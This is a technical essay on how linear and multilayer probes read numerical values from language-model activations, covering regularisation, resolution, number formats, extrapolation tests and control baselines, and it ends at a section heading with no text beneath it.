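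In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 named people, using an activation with 4,096 coordinates. They scaled the years to have a variance of 1, so a probe that always guessed the average would have a squared error of 1. An unregularised probe fitted to 80% of the people had a squared error of 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest. A probe fitted to all 8,000 had a training error of 0.067. Putting each of these three errors into the formulas gives a σ² of about 0.14.

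The best linear readout would therefore have an R² of about 0.86, compared with 0.62 for the fitted probe. About 0.24 of the probe's held-out error of 0.38 comes from having too few training examples. The remaining 0.14 is the lowest error that any linear readout of this activation could reach, and part of it may come from people whose birth year the model has not learned. Getting within 10% of that minimum would take training examples for about 45,000 people.

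A researcher cannot always extend the learning curve for token embeddings. Llama 3 8B has one embedding for each integer from 0 to 999, so a linear probe can never have more than 1,000 examples for its 4,096 weights. In later layers, new sentences can supply any number of activations. These help the probe average out the effects of context but add no new integers, so a curve based on sentences does not show how well the probe would do on integers outside its training data.

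### Shrinkage from a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty keeps a probe with few examples from choosing wild weights, but it also pulls the probe away from the correct ones. The size of the pull is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another. If v is the variance along a component and cov is its covariance with the target, the ridge weight is

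w = cov / (v + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty the weight would be cov/v, so ridge regression keeps a share v/(v + λ/n) of it.

Suppose the network uses the linear code for 0 to 999, and the penalty shrinks the probe's weight to 99% of its unpenalised value. The probe then returns 499.5 + 0.99 × (n − 499.5), which turns 472 into 472.3 and 999 into 994.0. R² is 0.9999, but the predictions round to the correct integer only for the hundred values from 450 to 549. This error is easy to correct by fitting a straight line that maps the predictions to the true values.

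Such a line doesn't help when the fine detail lies in directions with little variance. An unpenalised linear readout is exact on the artificial code that adds one-hot digits, scaled down a hundredfold, to the logarithmic code. But the variance in the digit directions is only 0.00001, so with λ/n at 0.001 the probe keeps about 1% of the weight it needs in those directions. Its RMSE is about 140, almost the same as without the digits.

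A penalty can also make a learning curve look flat too early. Emneby and colleagues fitted a ridge probe to the same birth years with λ = 10,000. Its squared error was 0.27 on the training data and 0.28 on held-out data, and such close agreement normally means that more data would not help. But the estimated floor for a linear readout is 0.14, half the held-out error. Much of the excess error probably comes from shrinkage, because λ/n is at least 1.25, which at least halves the weight on any component with a variance of 1.25 or less. Researchers should repeat the curve with weaker penalties before treating a plateau as a limit of the activations.

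### An exact code that failed the test

Probes trained by gradient descent can also be inaccurate because training may stop far from the best weights. A control experiment in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) illustrates this. Wallace, Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of embedding then in common use. Word2Vec and GloVe store one vector per word, ELMo builds its vectors from characters, and BERT builds them from pieces of words.

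They trained linear regression and three-layer network probes to predict a number's value from its embedding. For each of three ranges (0 to 99, 0 to 999 and 0 to 9,999), they shuffled the integers, trained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%, repeating this with five different shuffles. As a positive control, they replaced the embedding with the base-10 logarithm of the number. The table gives the RMSE of the three-layer probe.

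| Input to the probe | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the number | 1.20 | 11.23 | 275.50 |
| ELMo | 2.35 | 13.48 | 62.20 |
| GloVe | 2.23 | 13.77 | 174.21 |
| Word2Vec | 2.34 | 18.77 | 333.47 |
| BERT | 3.21 | 29.00 | 431.78 |

A number can be recovered exactly from its logarithm, but on the widest range the probe's error on the logarithm was 275.50, more than four times its error on ELMo. Ranking these inputs by probe error would therefore wrongly place ELMo above the logarithm in how exactly it stores numbers.

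Lack of data is unlikely to explain the error, since the probe had 8,000 training integers and a single input coordinate. Its form was probably adequate too, because a network of this type computes a piecewise linear function, and about 70 pieces are enough to stay within 0.5 of the right answer from 1 to 9,999. Training was difficult because half of the integers, those from 5,000 up, lie within 0.3 units of each other on the logarithmic scale. At the top of the range, the output has to change by about 23,000 for each unit of input, and gradient descent is slow to learn such steep functions. The results also varied greatly between shuffles, with a standard deviation of 136.

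Wallace and colleagues had first tried using the number itself as the input. This did even worse on large ranges, although linear regression would have solved the task exactly. They tried many other network designs and rescaled the inputs, without success. They suspected that the raw values were too large or too variable for the network.

The failed control weakens the conclusion that BERT is less exact than the other models. On the widest range, the errors for BERT and Word2Vec are not far above the same probe's error on an exact code. On 0 to 999, BERT's error is well above the control's, but the control tests only one simple exact code, and others may be harder for the probe to learn. ELMo's low error is firmer evidence, because a successful readout limits how imprecise the embeddings can be, regardless of the control's result.

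### Resolution in a deterministic network

A deterministic network has no noise in the usual sense, but a readout that has to work in every sentence must treat variation in the activations unrelated to the quantity as noise. To measure resolution, a researcher can put 472 and 473 into many sentences and compare the gap between their average activations with the spread of individual activations around each average.

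Suppose the activation is one-dimensional and equals a = f(n) + ε, where f(n) is the average activation for the value n, and ε is the effect of context, which has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s. The best way to tell two equally likely neighbouring values apart is to put a threshold halfway between their averages. This gives the wrong answer 31% of the time if the gap between the averages is s, and 2.3% of the time if the gap is 4s.

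Fisher information expresses the same comparison for a value that can change continuously. It measures how sharply the probability of an activation responds to a small change in the value. Formally, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability. For the Gaussian example, the log-probability of a is −(a − f(n))²/2s² plus a constant. Its slope with respect to n is (a − f(n)) f′(n)/s², where f′(n) is the change in the average activation per unit of value. Since (a − f(n))² averages s², the Fisher information is

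I(n) = f′(n)²/s²

By the Cramér-Rao bound, any readout that is right on average has a variance of at least 1/I(n). Its typical error is therefore at least s/|f′(n)|, the spread across contexts divided by the gap per unit of value.

For the logarithmic code, f′(n) is 1/(n + 1), so the bound is s × (n + 1), which matches the way that code's residuals spread out as n grows. When s is 0.01, the bound at n = 472 is 4.7. A point on a circle of radius 1 and period 10 moves 0.63 along the circle each time n increases by 1. With the same noise in both coordinates, the bound is only 0.016, so rounding would almost always give the correct last digit.

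The bound can be too optimistic because Fisher information only measures how well the activations separate nearby values. If the activations contain the logarithmic code and the period-10 circle, each with noise of 0.01, the bound at 472 is still about 0.016. But 472 and 482 have the same position on the circle, and the logarithmic code is off by more than 5 in about 29% of cases, which is enough to put the estimate in the wrong period. The actual RMSE is more than 5, over 300 times the bound. Adding a circle of period 100 removes the ambiguity and reduces the error to about the bound.

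The bound can also be too high. It doesn't apply to readouts that are wrong on average, such as a ridge probe that shrinks its predictions, or to readouts that round to the nearest integer, which may have no error if the noise is small.

With many coordinates, the direction of the noise matters as much as its size. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, give the version for linear readouts:

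I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here f′ is the vector of changes in the average activation as the quantity changes, and Σ is the covariance of the noise. A linear readout can filter out variation in other directions, but not variation along f′. If the words around 472 shift its activation exactly as changing the number to 480 would, no readout of that activation can correct the error.

Estimating this quantity is difficult for the same reason as fitting a probe. When Kanitscheider and colleagues simulated 50 neurons whose information they knew, a decoder tested on held-out data underestimated it. The decoder needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to reach 90% of the true figure. Putting measured averages and covariances straight into the formula overestimated the information. Correcting for that bias worked better than decoding whenever there were more trials than neurons. With 250 trials, the corrected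 estimate was within 11% of the truth and the decoder within 24%. If the factor of 25 carried over to activations with 4,096 coordinates, a decoder would need about 100,000 sentences for each value.

Published measures of consistency are usually much coarser. For numbers in Mistral, Cacioli reported an average intraclass correlation of 0.95 across the five sentences, meaning that on average 95% of the variation came from differences between the numbers rather than between the sentences. Because the numbers ranged from 1 to 1,000, context could still shift the apparent value by a factor of about 1.5 if they lay along a single logarithmic axis. Cacioli also measured the distances between neighbouring test values but did not divide them by the spread across sentences, so these distances do not give the resolution either.

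The gaps between neighbouring numbers may also be uneven. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compared activations in six models and found extra distance between numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100. The effect was 3.9 to 12.7 times as large at 100 as at 10. If activations vary across contexts by a similar amount on both sides of 100, then 99 and 100 are easier to tell apart than 98 and 99, and a single figure for resolution would not show the difference.

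### Decoding angles from the mouse brain

Neuroscientists have used decoders in this way to measure how precisely a brain stores what an animal sees. A single neuron in the visual cortex responds differently each time the same image appears, and it was unclear whether that variation limits the precision of the cortex as a whole. For *High precision coding in visual cortex* (2021), Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once while mice looked at images at various angles. They then used linear regression to estimate the angle from the neurons' responses.

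The decoder could distinguish images whose angles differed by 0.35° in the primary visual cortex and 0.37° in higher visual areas. In behavioural experiments, mice could only tell apart angles that differed by about 29°. Stringer and colleagues conclude that later stages of processing, rather than noise in the visual cortex, limit the mouse's perception.

Other studies had found a closer match between neurons and behaviour. In Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the research, suggests that those studies recorded too few neurons, and notes that more neurons and more images allow finer measurements. If he is right, the larger errors in the earlier studies came from limited recordings. The result also limits what one can infer from behaviour. A language model that confuses two close numbers in its answers may still represent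 them differently in its activations.

### The ceiling set by number formats

Computers store each coordinate of an activation with limited precision, so even a perfectly consistent network has finite resolution. Language models commonly use one of two 16-bit formats. Bfloat16 keeps 8 significant binary digits, so a coordinate can hold every integer up to 2⁸, or 256. Half precision keeps 11, which raises the limit to 2¹¹, or 2,048. Above the limit, some integers round to the same value. In bfloat16, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart, so 473 rounds to 472.

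A single coordinate containing an integer's natural logarithm is worse. Near ln 472, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.031 apart, so about 15 consecutive integers share each value. In half precision, neighbouring integers start to share values at about 255.

These ceilings apply to one coordinate, and an activation has thousands. One coordinate could hold 400 and another 72, and a probe that computes in higher precision could add them. The code with one-hot digits needs only zeros and ones. Even if every coordinate held a multiple of the same logarithm, the multiples would round differently, and a readout could average out much of the rounding error. If the errors were independent, averaging 4,096 coordinates would make the typical error 64 times smaller, which is enough to recover 472 from bfloat16 values.

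Cacioli ran the models in half precision and checked the results against bfloat16; the correlation was at least 0.9999. This supports the overall geometry, but a correlation that high still allows discrepancies of about 1.4% of the spread, so the check is too coarse for neighbouring integers.

The probe can introduce its own rounding errors. If it computes its output in bfloat16, its outputs between 8,192 and 9,999 can only be multiples of 64. Its residuals then form a sawtooth, as they would if the activations encoded the quantity only to within bins 64 wide. Fitting and running the probe in higher precision avoids this.

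### Planting a known quantity

A calibration test can measure the combined effect of sample size, regularisation penalty, training and rounding on probe error. The test involves inserting a quantity of known precision into real activations and measuring how well the probe recovers it.

1. Collect the same activations, from the same number of sentences, as in the real experiment.
2. For each activation, draw an integer z from 0 to 999 at random, regardless of the text.
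3. Choose a direction, remove whatever the activations contain along it, and add c × (z + ε) in its place. Here c sets the strength of the signal, and ε is noise with a chosen standard deviation.
4. Store the result in the network's own number format.
5. Fit the probe exactly as in the real experiment and measure its held-out error on z.

Because the researcher chose ε, they know how well the best readout can do. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.26, rounding the best estimate gives the right integer about 95% of the time. An unpenalised linear probe with 4,096 coordinates and 6,400 examples would have an RMSE of about 0.43 and get 75% right, rising to about 93% with 45,000 examples. Repeating the test with a smaller c shows how weak a signal has to be before a ridge penalty hides it.

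If the probe misses a planted quantity that is exactly recoverable, its errors on the real quantity are not evidence that the network stores that quantity imprecisely. If it recovers the planted quantity but makes errors on the real one, the sample size, penalty and number format are less likely to be the cause, at least for a signal of similar form and strength. The network may still use a code that the probe can't decode, so the researcher should also plant other codes, such as circles for each digit. The probe in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* failed a simple version of this test, in which the activation contained only the logarithm.

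### Accurate readings and unused directions

Removing the penalty usually makes the probe more accurate when data are plentiful, but it can make the probe's weights a poor guide to what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues tested this by replacing the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the component from a person born in another decade. They then compared the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted with the second person's decade.

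Intervening with the unregularised probe gave a squared error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe, with its penalty chosen to make the intervention work best, reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the outcome of interventions reduced it to 6.4. The ridge probe's direction was 26° from this trained direction, while the unregularised probe's was 85° away, or nearly perpendicular.

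Chance correlations explain much of the difference. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to birth years has a small covariance with them. Without regularisation, the weight on that direction is the covariance divided by the variance of the activations along it. The weight is therefore typically about σ_f/(σ_v√n), where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target, σ_v is that of the activations along the direction, and n is the number of people. With 8,000 people and a σ_f of 1, an irrelevant direction gets a weight of about 0.01 if σ_v is 1, but about 1.1 if σ_v is 0.01. Of the 4,096 principal components, 3,976 had covariances within three standard errors of zero. A ridge penalty suppresses the weights on those with the lowest variance.

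Held-out data revealed the flaws of the unregularised probe on Llama-2-7B, but it does not always reveal such flaws. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer that another group had trained to predict the output of a simple random process with three hidden states. Its activations contain the probability of each state. On held-out sequences, the unregularised probe estimated these probabilities with a squared error of 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe. Yet moving the activations along the unregularised probe's directions had almost no effect on the network's output.

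At least the finest part of the accurate probe's reading probably came from directions with little variance, and the experiment gives no sign that the network uses them. The ridge probe, which differs mainly in suppressing such directions, had about eleven times the error. But the experiment doesn't show that the whole reading came from directions the network ignores. Although a single direction held 91.5% of the accurate probe's squared weight, its variance was only about 10⁻¹⁸, so it contributed less than a billionth of the variance in the predictions. Because the weight is so large, a tiny push in that direction can change the probe's output by any amount, while the network hardly responds. The failed intervention therefore shows mainly that the probe's weights point in the wrong direction.

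The best penalty therefore depends on the question. To measure how precisely the activations determine a quantity, a researcher should choose the penalty that gives the lowest held-out error. To find a direction that the network uses, they should choose it by the effect of interventions, even if the probe then predicts the quantity less accurately.

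## What failure to extrapolate shows

A probe fitted to the integers from 0 to 999 may read held-out integers in that range almost perfectly and still return 600 for 2,000. This failure does not rule out exact storage. Someone who knew the network's code could apply it to larger numbers, but the probe may never have found that code, or the network may use a different one for larger numbers.

### Random values, gaps and ends

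Researchers usually hold out values at random. If they hold out 20% of the integers, both neighbours of a held-out integer are in the training data about 64% of the time, so a probe can do well on any code that changes gradually with the value. A random split also tests the ends of the range only at isolated points, such as 0 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe misread four integers, including these two.

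A held-out gap is a harder test. If the researcher removes every integer from 400 to 499 from the training set, a test value can be 50 away from the nearest training value, but it still has training values on both sides. Extrapolation is harder still because the test values lie outside the probe's training range, so they have training values on only one side.

The probe's training range can be much narrower than the model's. A language model's training text usually includes many numbers above 999, so 1,500 may be outside the probe's training range but within the model's. If a value is outside the model's range too, the failure may come from the model. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* gives an example that involves no probe. NAQANet, a reading-comprehension model, scored 67.7 out of 100 on questions such as which field goal was the longest. Adding a random number from 1 to 20 to the numbers in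 each passage lowered the score by 3.6 points, and adding one from 21 to 100 lowered it by 27.3.

### The argument and its premises

The argument from failed extrapolation to inexact storage can be written out as follows:

1. If a network stores a quantity exactly, a single rule links value and activation.
2. A probe that reads held-out values accurately within its training range has learned that rule.
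3. A probe that has learned the rule also works outside its training range.
4. This probe does not work outside its training range.
5. Therefore the network does not store the quantity exactly.

The first premise holds only for the strictest of the three meanings of exact storage. A lookup table keeps every value distinct, and a readout fitted to all of its vectors recovers every value, but a probe fitted to only some of the vectors could not extrapolate to the rest. Failed extrapolation is therefore not evidence that the stored values are indistinct or that a readout can't recover them.

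The second premise is the weakest. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke that shows why. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit both addition and "quus" equally well. Quus is a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise equals 5. The past sums therefore don't determine whether the person's rule gives 125 or 5 for 68 and 57.

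A probe's training data have the same limitation. Many readouts agree on all activations for values from 0 to 999 but disagree at 1,500, and which one the researcher gets depends on the readout's form and the fitting procedure. Successful extrapolation leaves the same problem, because a probe that works up to 2,000 could still fail at 3,000.

### Wallace and colleagues: from 500 to 2,000

Wallace and colleagues fitted probes to a random 80% of the integers from −500 to 500 and plotted the predictions for numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. The predictions were accurate inside the training range but failed outside it. With word2vec embeddings, they fell almost steadily as the true values rose. With BERT embeddings, they mostly stayed near the highest training value.

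The paper does not specify whether linear regression or the three-layer ReLU network made these predictions. (ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) It was probably the network, which produced the main results for reading values from embeddings. The linear results are in an appendix and cover narrower ranges.

The strength of this evidence depends on the probe. Word2vec's vectors have 300 coordinates, so about 800 training integers would normally be more than enough to determine a linear probe. If linear regression had failed outside the training range, that would be good evidence against an exact linear code extending to 2,000. The ReLU network's failure is much weaker evidence, because a ReLU network can fail to extrapolate even when such a code exists.

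It is also unclear what the probe received for the lower half of the range in the word2vec result. The paper reports leaving word2vec and GloVe out of its tests on negative numbers because their vocabularies lack them, yet it gives results for both on ranges that include negatives.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the failure to neural models' general difficulty with extrapolation. They do not conclude that the embeddings are inexact.

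Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, partly explain why networks fail to extrapolate. They proved that a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent becomes linear outside its training data, along any direction from the origin. In their experiments, the networks became linear almost as soon as inputs left the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there always had an R² above 0.99.

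Continuing in a straight line helps with a linear target only if the network has learned the right line. Xu and colleagues proved that a network learns the right line when the training data cover every direction. Their networks made much larger errors on linear targets when one coordinate was constant in the training data or when some coordinates took only negative values. The embeddings of a few hundred integers are unlikely to cover every direction in a space of 300 or more dimensions.

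### Trask and colleagues: copying a number

A neural network can fail to extrapolate even when its input is the value itself. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to output the number they received. The networks had three hidden layers of eight units and differed only in the function applied in those layers. The researchers trained 100 networks with each function on numbers from −5 to 5 and tested them on every integer from −1,000 to 1,000. A network that always answered zero would have an average error of about 500.

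| Function in the hidden layers | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Tanh | 493.65 |
| ReLU | 83.63 |
| PReLU (a ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs) | 14.66 |
| None, so the network is linear | Below 0.0001 |

Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so the output of a tanh network has an upper limit. We would expect an average error of 493.65 if the output levelled off between 6 and 7, just above the largest training value.

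Each network here can be treated as a probe, or readout, whose input is a linear code with one coordinate. The code is exact and has no upper limit, yet only the linear readout extrapolated reliably. The second premise therefore fails for a multilayer probe even on the simplest exact code.

*A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) cites this experiment as evidence that neural networks struggle to extrapolate even the identity function, but leaves out that the linear network had almost no error. It also reviews Trask and colleagues' remedy, a module that represents quantities without a nonlinear function, and finds shortcomings in the module's architecture, convergence and transparency.

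The ReLU result does not quite match Xu and colleagues' theorem. Numbers from −5 to 5 cover both directions along a line, so the theorem predicts that a ReLU network trained on them would learn to copy any number. But the theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and these networks had only eight units per layer. Predictions based on the theorem may therefore overstate how well small multilayer probes extrapolate.

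### A logarithm read as a straight line

A linear probe can also fail outside its range because the code is curved. Suppose a network uses the noiseless logarithmic code, and a researcher fits a linear probe to the integers from 100 to 200. The best fit is

prediction = 150 + 146.4 × [log(n + 1) − 4.998]

The probe's R² is about 0.992 and its RMSE is 2.6. For n = 1,000, log(n + 1) is 6.909, so the probe returns 150 + 146.4 × 1.911, or about 430.

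A logarithmic readout of the same activations gives exactly 1,000, so the error of 570 comes entirely from the linear probe. Within the training range, the logarithm is close enough to a straight line for the probe to do well, but its residuals of about 6 at 100, −3 in the middle and 5 at 200 already show the curve.

A multilayer ReLU probe could remove even that warning sign. Suppose it learns the curve perfectly from 100 to 200 and then continues in a straight line, as Xu and colleagues' results suggest. The curve's slope at 200 is 201 per unit of the logarithm, so at 1,000 the probe returns 200 + 201 × log(1,001/201), or about 523. It would pass any test on random held-out values from the training range, and its residuals there would show no pattern, but its answer at 1,000 would be too low by about 477.

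Extrapolation can nevertheless distinguish a curved code from a noisy linear one when R² does not. With enough noise, a linear code would give a linear probe the same R² of 0.992 on 100 to 200. Noise makes the best linear probe shrink its predictions towards the mean by that factor, so on average it reads 1,000 as 150 + 0.992 × 850, or about 993. The two probes are equally accurate within the range, but at 1,000 the curved code produces an error of 570 and the noisy linear code an average error of 7. A large extrapolation error is therefore good evidence that the readout has the wrong shape, but poor evidence that the code is inexact.

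### Codes that repeat or change

The third premise can also fail, because the rule may give different numbers the same activations. On a circle of period 1,000, 42 and 1,042 have the same position, so even a probe that has learned the rule perfectly reads 1,042 as 42, and no other readout of that circle can tell them apart. This is a limit of the activations, but the code is still exact for numbers from 0 to 999.

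A code with one-hot digits can produce the same mistake for a different reason. Suppose the code has a fourth block of ten coordinates for the thousands digit. In training data from 0 to 999 that digit is always 0, so the data don't constrain the weights for the other nine digits. Standard software centres the data and uses the smallest weights that fit, which makes these weights zero. The probe then reads 1,042 as 42. Here the activations for 42 and 1,042 differ, but the probe's weights don't distinguish them.

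To tell these cases apart, the researcher can refit the probe on data that include numbers above 999. The new probe will read 1,042 correctly from the digits but not from the circle. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues used a similar check on a robot-control model in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026). Probes fitted to ordinary scenes failed on altered scenes, but refitting them to the altered scenes partly restored their performance.

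A real language model may encode numbers differently where the tokenisation changes. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses one token for 999 but at least two for 1,000. For 1,000, a probe on the last token's activation therefore reads from a position that holds only part of the numeral, after the model has combined that part with an earlier token. The model may represent both numbers exactly, but in different ways. A probe on token embeddings cannot extrapolate past 999 at all, because 1,000 has no single embedding.

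BERT splits some numbers into pieces, and Wallace and colleagues note that two numbers of similar size can be split very differently. This may be why the probe for BERT did so badly outside the range it was trained on. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a break at 100 in GPT-J, which suggests that a network's code for numbers can also change when the number of tokens stays the same.

Another possible reason is normalisation. BERT, like other transformers, rescales its activations to keep their length within limits. A linear probe multiplies the activation by fixed weights, so its output also has an upper limit, however large the number is. Suppose that before rescaling, an activation has two coordinates, n/1,000 and 1. Dividing both by the vector's length makes every linear readout level off as n grows, but it leaves their ratio unchanged, so a readout that takes the ratio still recovers n exactly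 at any size.

### Digits that extrapolate without any size

A probe can extrapolate even if the network does not represent how large a number is. For example, if the network stores each digit as a one-hot vector, which does not track the number's overall size, a linear probe still works on new numbers as long as each digit has appeared in each position in the training data.

If a digit never appears in a position in the training data, the smallest-weight fit treats it as the average of the digits that do. When the training data run from 0 to 899, the hundreds digits average 4, so the probe outputs 480 for 980. When the data run from 0 to 950, they include a 9 in the hundreds position, and the probe outputs 980 correctly. The table gives the probe's output for different splits.

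| Training values | Test value | Linear code | One-hot digits | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of 0 to 999 | 472 | 472 | 472 | About 500 |
| 0 to 999 without 350 to 449 | 420 | 420 | 420 | 511 |
| 0 to 999 without 400 to 499 | 472 | 472 | 528 | 505 |
| 0 to 950 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 475 |
| 0 to 899 | 980 | 980 | 480 | 450 |
| 0 to 999 | 1,042 | 1,042 | 42 | 500 |

The two gaps are equally wide, but only the gap from 400 to 499 removes a hundreds digit from the training data. Comparing them can therefore distinguish a digit code from a linear one, which testing on randomly held-out values cannot do. A researcher who ran only the test above 950 could easily mistake the digit code for a representation of size.

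Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, describe a similar condition for binary digits. For a network to learn what a digit means, they write, the digit must have been both 0 and 1 during training. They trained a network to output the height of a repeating wave at numbers from 0 to 0.7, then tested it on numbers from 0.7 to 1. The first binary digit is 1 only from 0.5 upwards, so training data that stopped at 0.4 would not be enough.

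With binary digits as input, the network continued a sine wave of 24 cycles well beyond 0.7. Numbers from 0.75 upwards begin with two 1s, so the network was handling a combination of familiar digits that was absent from the training data. When the input was the number itself, the network could not fit the wave even inside the training range. But with a wave of 17 cycles, even with binary input, the errors were larger and varied widely between training runs, and Powell and colleagues do not propose a mechanism.

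Trask and colleagues found that a network can fail on new numbers even when its training numbers include every number word. They trained networks to turn phrases such as "five hundred and fifteen" into values, using 169 numbers from 0 to 1,000. A standard recurrent network with a linear output layer had an average error of 0.003 on the training numbers and 29.4 on the test numbers. With their arithmetic module as the output layer, the test error was 0.41. Because they trained each network as a whole, the improvement could come from a better representation, a better readout, or both.

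### The same values in another notation

Extrapolation failures resemble failures on a new notation, where the values stay the same but are written differently. The probes that Yuchi and colleagues fitted to one notation did badly on the other, but a single probe fitted to both did well on both.

Mistral-7B has a common code for magnitude across notations, but the argument from failed extrapolation would imply that it doesn't. Yuchi and colleagues describe the probes fitted to one notation as underdetermined, because the training data contained only one kind of example. A probe fitted to a narrow range of values can be underdetermined for the same reason.

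The R² values for the other notation, 0.56 and 0.34, also do not show what kind of errors the probes made. If every prediction were too high by 0.66 standard deviations, R² would be 1 − 0.66², or about 0.56, and subtracting a constant would correct the error. If the predictions were scattered at random around the true values with the same typical error, R² would also be 0.56, but subtracting a constant would not correct it. Reporting the average error and the correlation alongside R² would distinguish the two cases.

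### Readable remainders and failed additions

A model may also fail on larger numbers even when probes read smaller ones well. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits. In one version, they added an artificial number encoding to the token embeddings and used extra training objectives to make numerical information easier to read from the activations. This version answered 97.69% of additions correctly for numbers of up to 15 digits, 26.65% for 16 or 17 digits and 0.10% for 18 or 19.

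Barman and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict points on a circle from the activation just before the answer. The probes recovered the last digits of the two numbers being added with 99.6% and 99.8% accuracy, and the last digit of their sum with 84.8%. They conclude that better access to numerical information is not enough for a model to extend addition to longer numbers.

This is weaker evidence about storage than it may appear, because the probes used only numbers from 0 to 999, while the additions failed on numbers with at least 16 digits. The model could have stored the longer numbers exactly but added them wrongly, or it could have failed to store them exactly. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not fully separate these possibilities. Even for short numbers, the last digit is only part of the value, and the probe for the last two digits of the sum was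 right only 9.6% of the time.

The version without the artificial encoding shows that it is also unsafe to infer from a probe's failure that the model cannot compute a digit. The probe read the last digit of the sum correctly only 12.7% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but the model answered 94.44% of additions within its training range correctly. If it did about as well on numbers below 1,000, it must have worked out the last digit somewhere the probe did not find it. For answers that take several tokens, it could have done so after writing the first one.

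Another of their experiments suggests that at least some of the failures have a cause other than storage. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on additions of up to 20 digits. With ordinary training, it got no additions right when the numbers had 21 to 24 digits. When they also gave the model a signal marking each digit's place in its number, it answered 72.85% correctly at 21 or 22 digits and 34.20% at 23 or 24. The signal contains no rule for adding or carrying and only helps the model line up the digits, so the original model failed at least partly because it didn't line them up correctly.

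### Designing a fair test

A fair test of extrapolation should change the value and as little else as possible. In Llama 3 8B, the integers from 100 to 999 are suitable because each has three digits, is a single token, and is common enough to have appeared in the training data. The surrounding sentences should also be the same for small and large values.

The researcher can then fit each probe to two different splits:

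| Split | Training values | Held-out gap | Held-out ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit appears in every position | 150 to 949, except the gap | 450 to 549 | 100 to 149 and 950 to 999 |
| Some hundreds digits are missing | 200 to 799, except the gap | 450 to 549 | 100 to 199 and 800 to 999 |

(In the first split, the hundreds digit is never 0, but this is also true of the test values.)

A linear probe on a linear code passes both tests. A linear probe on one-hot digits passes the first test but fails at the ends of the second. If a probe fails in the gap as well as at the ends, the code may be a lookup table, or the probe may have too little data. If the probe passes in the gap but fails at both ends of both splits, a curved code is more likely.

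Several readout forms are necessary, because one may fail only because it has the wrong shape. The second split is especially informative for circular probes like Levy and Geva's. If the ten hundreds digits lie on a circle, the digits 2 to 7 are enough to fix its position, so the probe should read 8 and 9 correctly without training examples of either. If the digits are one-hot, the probe would place 8 and 9 at the average of the points for 2 to 7, which is halfway between 4 and 5. Holding out random integers cannot distinguish these codes, because every digit still appears in the training data.

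Two controls help interpret a failure to extrapolate. The researcher can refit the probe on the full range, with random values held out, to check whether it can decode the larger numbers at all. They can also plant a known code in the same activations and test the probe on it with the same splits. If the probe cannot extrapolate on a planted linear code, its failure on the real quantity is not evidence against a linear code in the network.

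A report should give the error at several distances from the training range, because a single average hides how the probe fails. The linear probe for the logarithmic code, fitted to values from 100 to 200, has an error of 8 at 210, 46 at 300, 172 at 500 and 570 at 1,000. With one-hot digits and training data from 0 to 899, the probe never sees a 9 in the hundreds place, so the error jumps to 500 at 900 and stays there up to 999. If the readout levels off, the error eventually grows by one for each further integer.

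A probe's accuracy can fall as the test numbers get further from its training range. Wallace and colleagues trained a probe to pick the largest of five numbers from 0 to 150, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With ELMo embeddings, the probe was right 65% of the time on numbers from 151 to 160, 57% on numbers from 151 to 180 and 38% on numbers from 151 to 200. With word2vec embeddings, it did no better than guessing even on numbers from 151 to 160.

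## Untrained networks and other control baselines

A probe trained on ELMo's embeddings did better than guessing on numbers above the probe's training range, but so did a probe trained on the embeddings of an untrained network. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* reports this second result for a small network with random initial weights that reads numerals character by character. The probe picked the largest of five numbers 80% of the time for numbers from 151 to 160, 47% for 151 to 180, and 41% for 151 to 200. It did better than the ELMo probe on the first and last of these ranges.

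A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score the same probe gets when one possible source of its success is missing.

| Baseline | What changes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | An arbitrary vector replaces each value's activation | What the probe achieves when nothing carries over from one value to another |
| Shuffled or random targets | The activations stay the same, but the targets have nothing to do with them | How well the probe can memorise or exploit leaks between training and test data |
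| Untrained network | The weights are random, but the architecture and input stay the same | What the input and architecture supply without learning |
| Digits only | The probe reads the numeral's digits, without a network | What anyone could recover from the text itself |

### What random weights keep

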